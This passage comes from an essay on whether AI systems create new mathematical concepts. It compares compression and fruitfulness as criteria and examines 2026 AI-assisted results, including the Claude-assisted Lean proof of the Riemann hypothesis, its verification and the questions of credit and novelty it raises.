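| HR's preference for few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Programs from GPT-4o, without further improvement | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Improved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Improved programs with a library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The best-scoring program that came with a library reused many of the stored pieces. But the library raised the average score in one setting and lowered it in two, and all three differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the library sped up early progress in two of the settings and then caused "lock-in", because the language model kept building on the same pieces and produced less varied programs. Reuse is therefore weak evidence that a stored piece is a good concept.

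### Learning what mathematicians value

Simplicity is a useful guide, since preferring concepts with few construction steps was the best of HR's rules in the table. But the improved programs did more than twice as well when they started from basic arithmetic. Starting from zero, successor and equality, the system reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors, which is one step short of the refactorable numbers. When it started from basic arithmetic, it also reached primes.

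All of these concepts were already on the list, and the system got no credit for good concepts that weren't, so the experiment measured rediscovery. A scoring program that does well on this test may have learned what textbook concepts have in common. That could help the search find new concepts, but it could also steer the search away from anything unfamiliar.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which results mathematicians single out, rather than fixing a list in advance. The main data came from Mathlib, the largest shared library of mathematics in Lean, where contributors single out theorems by listing them as a file's main results, linking them from lists such as "100 theorems", or referring to them by name. Gangloff fitted a weighted sum of features that can be computed once a theorem has a proof, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement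 and the depth of the chain of earlier results behind it. The model ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield 78% to 83% of the time, depending on how it had been singled out, compared with 50% for guessing. The length of the proof relative to the statement, a measure close to compression, scored only 67% to 69% by itself.

The model was much worse at choosing between similar theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real results, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the model ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. This small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant. A system could therefore use such a score to discard obvious rubbish, but a mathematician would still have to decide exactly what to state.

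### Concepts that change the search

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2026), by Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search for a solution. Its first example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners are removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying arrangements is hopeless, because each failure rules out little more than that one arrangement. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work. Placing dominoes more cleverly will not lead to this argument, because it requires the concept of colour.

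Asvin G. calls colouring an explicit concept, because it makes a new kind of step available. An implicit concept only changes which of the existing steps a solver tries first, like the move probabilities in AlphaGo or Leela. Explicit concepts have the advantage that people can share them and combine them with others. He suggests five marks of a good concept:

1. One step with it gives as much information as many steps without it.
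2. It helps with a whole family of problems.
3. It breaks a hard problem into parts that one can check separately.
4. It opens questions that nobody could ask before.
5. It reveals structure that different fields share.

Leonhard Euler's work on the bridges of Königsberg has all of these except perhaps the third. He counted the bridges that met at each piece of land and showed that no walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. The underlying idea, a graph of points joined by lines, applies to every such puzzle. It also led to new questions, such as how the numbers of points, lines and faces of a graph drawn on a sphere are related, and the answer connected counting with the study of surfaces.

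Asvin G. argues that current AI systems can't take Euler's step, because their concepts stay fixed while they work on a single problem. A language model's weights do stay fixed, but the model can write a definition into its reasoning and use it in later steps. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out inventing useful definitions, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do so.

Gangloff's *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) goes further, claiming that the architecture current systems share cannot reach some mathematics, however long they search. It identifies the recurring bottleneck as creating new stable primitives rather than new combinations. This claim depends heavily on what "primitive" means. If a primitive is a concept that nobody could define in older terms, then even Euler's count of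 bridges was not one. But AM produced several, including primes, if a primitive is a combination that mathematicians go on to treat as a unit.

### Short descriptions and fruitful ones

Asvin G. accepts that compression captures part of what makes a concept good, since a concept that leads quickly to a solution also gives a short description of it. But he objects that compression leaves out the new questions a concept lets people ask. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that near a large number X, roughly one number in log X is prime. The Riemann zeta function gave mathematicians a brief way to restate this, and also let them ask where the function equals zero, which determines how far the count of primes can differ from Gauss's estimate. For the same reason, Asvin G. doubts that a 10,000-page computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy mathematicians if it contained no reusable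 ideas.

A defender of compression can reply that the criterion counts all later uses, including those in mathematics developed after the concept was introduced. If the 12-symbol phrase turns out to have a thousand uses instead of ten, naming it saves 10,987 symbols instead of 97. A fruitful concept has many uses, so on this view fruitfulness is a form of compression that takes time to appear.

This reply works only in part. A program can easily generate a million trivial theorems about a pointless definition, and naming the definition would then save a great deal of space. Excluding such cases means counting only the uses that matter, which brings back the question of what is interesting. The reply also leaves nobody able to compute whether a concept meets the criterion when the concept is new.

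Gangloff's results suggest that this second difficulty is real. For theorems, information about later use did not improve the predictions. For definitions, the features available at the start identified those that Mathlib's contributors list as main definitions only 61% of the time, compared with 68% for later use. A language model asked to judge the definitions was right 55% of the time. Gangloff therefore suggests that a program should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

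In 1976, the program AM defined the numbers that are a sum of two primes in exactly one way, and marked the concept for deletion unless connections with other concepts turned up soon. It is hard to decide how long to wait, because the value of a concept can take decades to become clear, as it did with Riemann's zeta function.

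## The proofs of 2026: new ideas or new links between old ones

In 2026 language models helped settle several famous problems, including the central question about Riemann's zeta function. This was far beyond what AM or HR could do. But a proof can be correct and important without containing a new concept, because a theorem's importance depends largely on what follows from it. To find out whether the proof contains a new idea, somebody has to understand it and compare it with what mathematicians already knew.

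Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Proofs in Lean cannot settle the old dispute about expressive power, because every new definition in them reduces to notions that Lean already had. The question is whether any of the ideas in these proofs were new to people.

### Unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. In a square grid with a spacing of 1/√65, a point far from the edges has 16 others at distance 1, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². This makes about 8n pairs in all. Larger grids can use numbers with more such representations, so the best count from grids grows slightly faster than n. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. For any ε > 0, he expected fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. Refuting the conjecture requires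 arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had found a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, pointed out that many of the ideas were already in the literature. But nobody had realised that they were enough to refute the conjecture.

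### Zeros on the critical line

For s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has a natural extension to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros lie on the critical line, the vertical line of numbers with real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line.

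The zeros limit how irregular the primes can be. If no zero has a real part above θ, a refined version of Gauss's estimate for the number of primes up to X is wrong by at most about X^θ, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and with θ = 1/2 the error in the estimate is at most about 10¹², again ignoring that factor.

In August, a proof found with Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to be on the critical line from slightly over 5/12 to slightly over 2/3. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of asking for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) traces the proof's two key ingredients to work more than twenty years old. One, due to Enrico Bombieri, relies on inertia, the fact that a change of coordinates preserves the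 numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. The signature of a knot is the difference between these two numbers for a matrix built from the knot. The other ingredient, from a paper by Murty and Zaharescu, concerns how often zeros occur at a given distance from each other and does not assume the Riemann hypothesis.

Ye proves a bound of the same kind directly from the two older papers, and asks whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude. If so, the model's contribution was to recombine two known tools. That was evidently not easy, since the specialists who had both tools had not done it.

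Accounts differ on who should get credit for the result. According to Claude (2026), the paper that presents it, the argument is the model's own, and Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Ye credits Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, "using Claude".

Human groundwork is also visible in September's results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of viscous fluids such as water. The question is whether smooth flows always stay smooth. OpenAI announced a solution and formalised it in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described his progress with Alpöge on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their progress to a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

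### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 and Understanding AI counts 706. About a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that for some θ below 1, no zero has a real part above θ. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's proof gave θ = 7/8. This limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁴ to about 10²¹, or roughly 5% of the total. The full hypothesis implies a much smaller limit. But Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the "vast majority" of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker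 one.

The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of its techniques, so they were well placed to recognise them. The theorem is therefore a clear example of an important result with little conceptual novelty, at least if a new concept means a new mathematical object or definition.

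It also shows that experts can be wrong about whether a problem needs a new concept, so a problem's age and difficulty are poor evidence that its proof contains one.

A second proof, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), soon followed. It works with the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions. It bounds a certain sum up to X by splitting it into parts, which leave relative errors of about X^(−1/576), X^(−1/600) and X^(−65/1152). The second shrinks most slowly, so the final bound is about X^(599/600). For X = 10²⁴, this is only about 9% smaller than X, but the percentage grows with X, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the exponent be below 1 by some fixed amount, however small.

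### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary mathematical paper. He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that this was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports.

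The Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct the next day, in a joint statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They checked four things:

1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
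4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another's work is not circular here, because Lean's kernel is a small, strictly logical program that works nothing like a language model. Versions of the kernel also exist in several programming languages and are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

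The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but a checker can accept a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. The communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain "the new ideas in this proof", so they expected the proof to contain some.

The length of the code is not evidence of new ideas. In September, Anthropic had AI agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The translation took about 13 million lines, but number theorists had understood the proof since the 1990s. Alpöge has also acknowledged that his code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

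### Multiplicity without derivatives

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, in a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's argument concerns a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about equations modulo a prime. For an elliptic curve, the simpler statement is that the number aₚ lies between −2√p and 2√p. The curve with a₅ = −2 satisfies this, since 2√5 is about 4.5. The square root corresponds to the real part 1/2 in the original hypothesis.

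In outline, Stepanov's method works as follows:

1. Construct a polynomial that is not identically zero but equals zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Make sure that each solution is a zero of high multiplicity m, as 3 is a double zero of (x − 3)².
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If there are N solutions, then N × m ≤ D, so N is at most D/m.

For example, if D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. One can detect multiplicity with derivatives, because both (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it is hard to find a counterpart to multiplicity for them.

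Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible and then show that this conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,000 in absolute value has to be zero. Number theorists have long used such arguments, and the difficulty is constructing suitable objects.

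The proof does this with theta lifts, which mathematicians had used for decades. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, such as a modular form, into another. In Alpöge's account, work on a simpler "toy setting" led him and Claude to consider a chain of lifts in which each lift would imitate multiplicity. Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts to handle a sum over the whole numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for X = 1,000,000.

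Alpöge thinks this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he adds, "what else could it be?" The number may look natural afterwards, since the Riemann hypothesis is about errors of the size of a square root. It is stranger that the chain gets longer as the problem grows. A theta lift is normally used to move from one setting to another, but here a very large number of them together replace something that whole numbers lack. If the early readings are right, this new use of a known tool is the best candidate for a new idea in the proof, though nobody outside the project has yet established how much of the proof depends on it.

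### Alpöge's contribution and Claude's

Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that the note lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November. The first is the Stepanov determinant, a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge then chose the direction and the analogies to explore. He says he was guiding the work towards combining two quite different ideas from the toy setting, one of them "already new and shocking". Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances were beyond his command of the mathematics.

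Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits the early stages, when Alpöge was steering. It fits the later ones less well, because Alpöge then had to catch up with the AI and work out what it had done.

Lean can check the proof but not this history, which rests mainly on Alpöge's word. He works for Anthropic, which went public in the same week. That is no reason to think he is wrong, and he claims less for himself than he might have. A full record of the exchanges would be better evidence, because it would show who first proposed each step and how many of Claude's other suggestions failed. Researchers could also give the same model the toy setting without Alpöge's guidance and see whether it takes the same direction. They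 would need a version trained before 20 November, since later ones may have learned the answer.

If the account is accurate, Claude did some of what Poincaré expected of intuition, because it picked out fruitful steps from a huge number of possible ones. The account is also relevant to Asvin G.'s claim that current systems can't create an explicit concept while working on a single problem, since Claude at least seems to have proposed a new kind of step during a six-week project.

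Its judgement about the problem as a whole was much worse. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One mistake doesn't show how well calibrated a model is, and people's forecasts were also poor. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a resolution around 2035. Terence Tao had suggested in October that a solution was unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

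### Shorter proofs and first readings

Alpöge predicted that others would greatly simplify the proof. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions in Lean. Several mathematicians began writing explanations, mostly with help from language models. The shortest explanation, described in MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), is a six-page note by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley.

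| Version | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean library | 17.4 million lines | Complete |
| Sernau and colleagues' readable version | about 300,000 lines | Complete |
| Sernau and colleagues' compact version | about 76,000 lines | Complete |
| Exposition by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | Long reconstruction, without full human review |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Long reconstruction, without full human review |
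| Exposition by Rubinstein (22 November) | 265 pages | Some intermediate results still lack readable proofs |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | Reduces the hypothesis to one inequality |

The compact version is less than half a percent of the original's length, so most of the original code was unnecessary. But the version meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the easiest to understand. The lengths of the Lean versions also exclude any Mathlib definitions and theorems they use.

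Holtz's note shows what a reader can extract from such a proof. It starts from the von Mangoldt function, whose value at n is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. Its value is log 2 at 8 and 0 at 6. Holtz uses this function to build a weighted sum that picks up inert primes, which remain prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, 3 is inert, but 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), so it is not inert.

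She then samples the sum only at fourth powers j⁴, each with weight 4j³. The weight roughly compensates for the numbers left out, because

(j + 1)⁴ − j⁴ = 4j³ + 6j² + 4j + 1

Under her fourth-power criterion, the Riemann hypothesis is true if the resulting total grows no faster than about T^(2+ε) for every ε > 0, where T is the largest j in the sample. The largest number sampled is T⁴, so the limit is about its square root, as one would expect. A zero off the critical line would make the total swing upwards until it exceeded the limit.

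Holtz proves this implication using only results known before 20 November. She does not prove that the total stays within the limit, which is the hardest part and still depends on the Lean proof. Her note therefore doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, but it shows other mathematicians which inequality they need to understand.

A footnote in Alpöge's note suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne, known as Weil II, which extends the version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. An AI-generated account of the proof appeared online. Zhang (2026) rewrote it for mathematicians in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* because it was "not well-polished", and made no claim to originality. Three proofs already existed, by Deligne, Gérard Laumon and Nicholas Katz, and Katz's was a variant of Laumon's. The fourth establishes no new result, but it shows that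 at least one idea from the project can be understood without the 17 million lines.

Extending the method to other functions would also suggest that the idea is reusable. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. An independent check found that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Nobody has yet confirmed that those axioms match the published theorems, so the evidence is provisional.

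### Whether new links are new ideas

Critics of the Riemann proof mostly accept that it is correct. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable exposition first. In a remark that The New Indian Express connects with the Riemann proof, Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the landscape barren.

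These complaints are fair about how little people understood in the first days, but weaker as claims about what the proof contains. Radziwiłł had praised the quasi-Riemann result, whose proof he and other experts had been able to study. Rubinstein's and Holtz's explanations and Zhang's note suggest that the landscape may not stay barren. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, takes a more open view. He found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, but said the proof could rank among the "absolute pinnacles" of mathematics once people properly understand it.

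An essay on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier claims more broadly that no AI has yet built a substantial new framework in mathematics. A framework is a system of definitions and methods that other people can work within for decades, such as the theory of weights that Deligne developed for Weil II. The claim is right on present evidence. According to the early readings, the Riemann proof relies on mathematics that people developed, namely elliptic curves, theta functions and parts of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with symmetry.

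But building a new framework is a very high standard. Most mathematicians never do it either, and nobody concludes that they have no ideas. The absence of a new framework is good evidence against the most ambitious claims for AI, but weak evidence about whether AI forms smaller concepts.

In March, Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure" that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. He therefore treated such a connection as comparable to new mathematics. The Riemann proof seems closer to a connection, although the areas were already linked. Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, and mathematicians have compared whole numbers with polynomials for more than a century. The proof seems to use the relation in a new way, with a long chain of lifts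 playing the role of multiplicity.

Connecting two fields can be conceptual work if it lets people translate problems from one into the other. Euler's graphs were valuable for a similar reason. A link that solves only one problem is less of a concept, even if the problem is famous. By this standard, the August result on zeros is a successful combination, but its wider use is still unclear. The connection behind the Riemann proof is more of a concept, because Alpöge carried it from the toy setting to the zeta function and the same approach works for Dirichlet L-functions.

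The unit-distance counterexample, the August result and the quasi-Riemann proof all drew heavily on known ideas, so people who dismiss all of this as recombination are partly right. But "recombination" covers everything from a routine calculation to the natural slope of a knot. It would be more informative to ask how hard the combination was to find and whether it helps with anything else.

### Looking for ideas in a machine-checked proof

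A proof that nobody has fully read may contain useful ideas that nobody has noticed. To look for them, researchers could list the definitions and intermediate results that appear in the compact version but not in Mathlib, then use the compression criterion to find which ones save the most space. Many would be mere technical conveniences. Claude also helped shorten the proof, so the surviving definitions may partly reflect what is convenient for a language model.

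Counting how often a proof uses each idea could miss the most important one. The choice of √X lifts, for example, may appear only once. It would help to remove one idea at a time and have a prover try to fill the gap. If a familiar lemma fills it, the idea was a convenience. The idea is probably essential if filling the gap makes the proof much longer or the prover always fails, although failure may also reflect the prover's limits.

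Experts would then have to check whether the idea was already in the literature. This is becoming easier because AI systems have begun to translate whole bodies of mathematics into Lean. By November, Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which covers tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. A program could search such a library for a result equivalent to a candidate idea. It would miss equivalent ideas in a very different form and anything the library lacks, as with Colton's refactorable numbers.

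A second proof by another route would offer a different kind of evidence. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a generalised Riemann hypothesis that covers more functions than Alpöge's proof. His 940-page draft appeared online hours after Alpöge's announcement, but it is far from finished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 still has a note to state and prove the main theorems, and that within about eight hours readers had pointed out problems they found using AI models. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the proof credible and says its approach is completely different.

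If Masullo can complete the proof, mathematicians can compare it with the machine-assisted one. An idea that appears in both, perhaps in different language, may be one that the theorem requires. An idea that appears only in the machine-assisted proof could be a needless complication, or it could be a concept that a person had not found in 12 years of work on the same problem.
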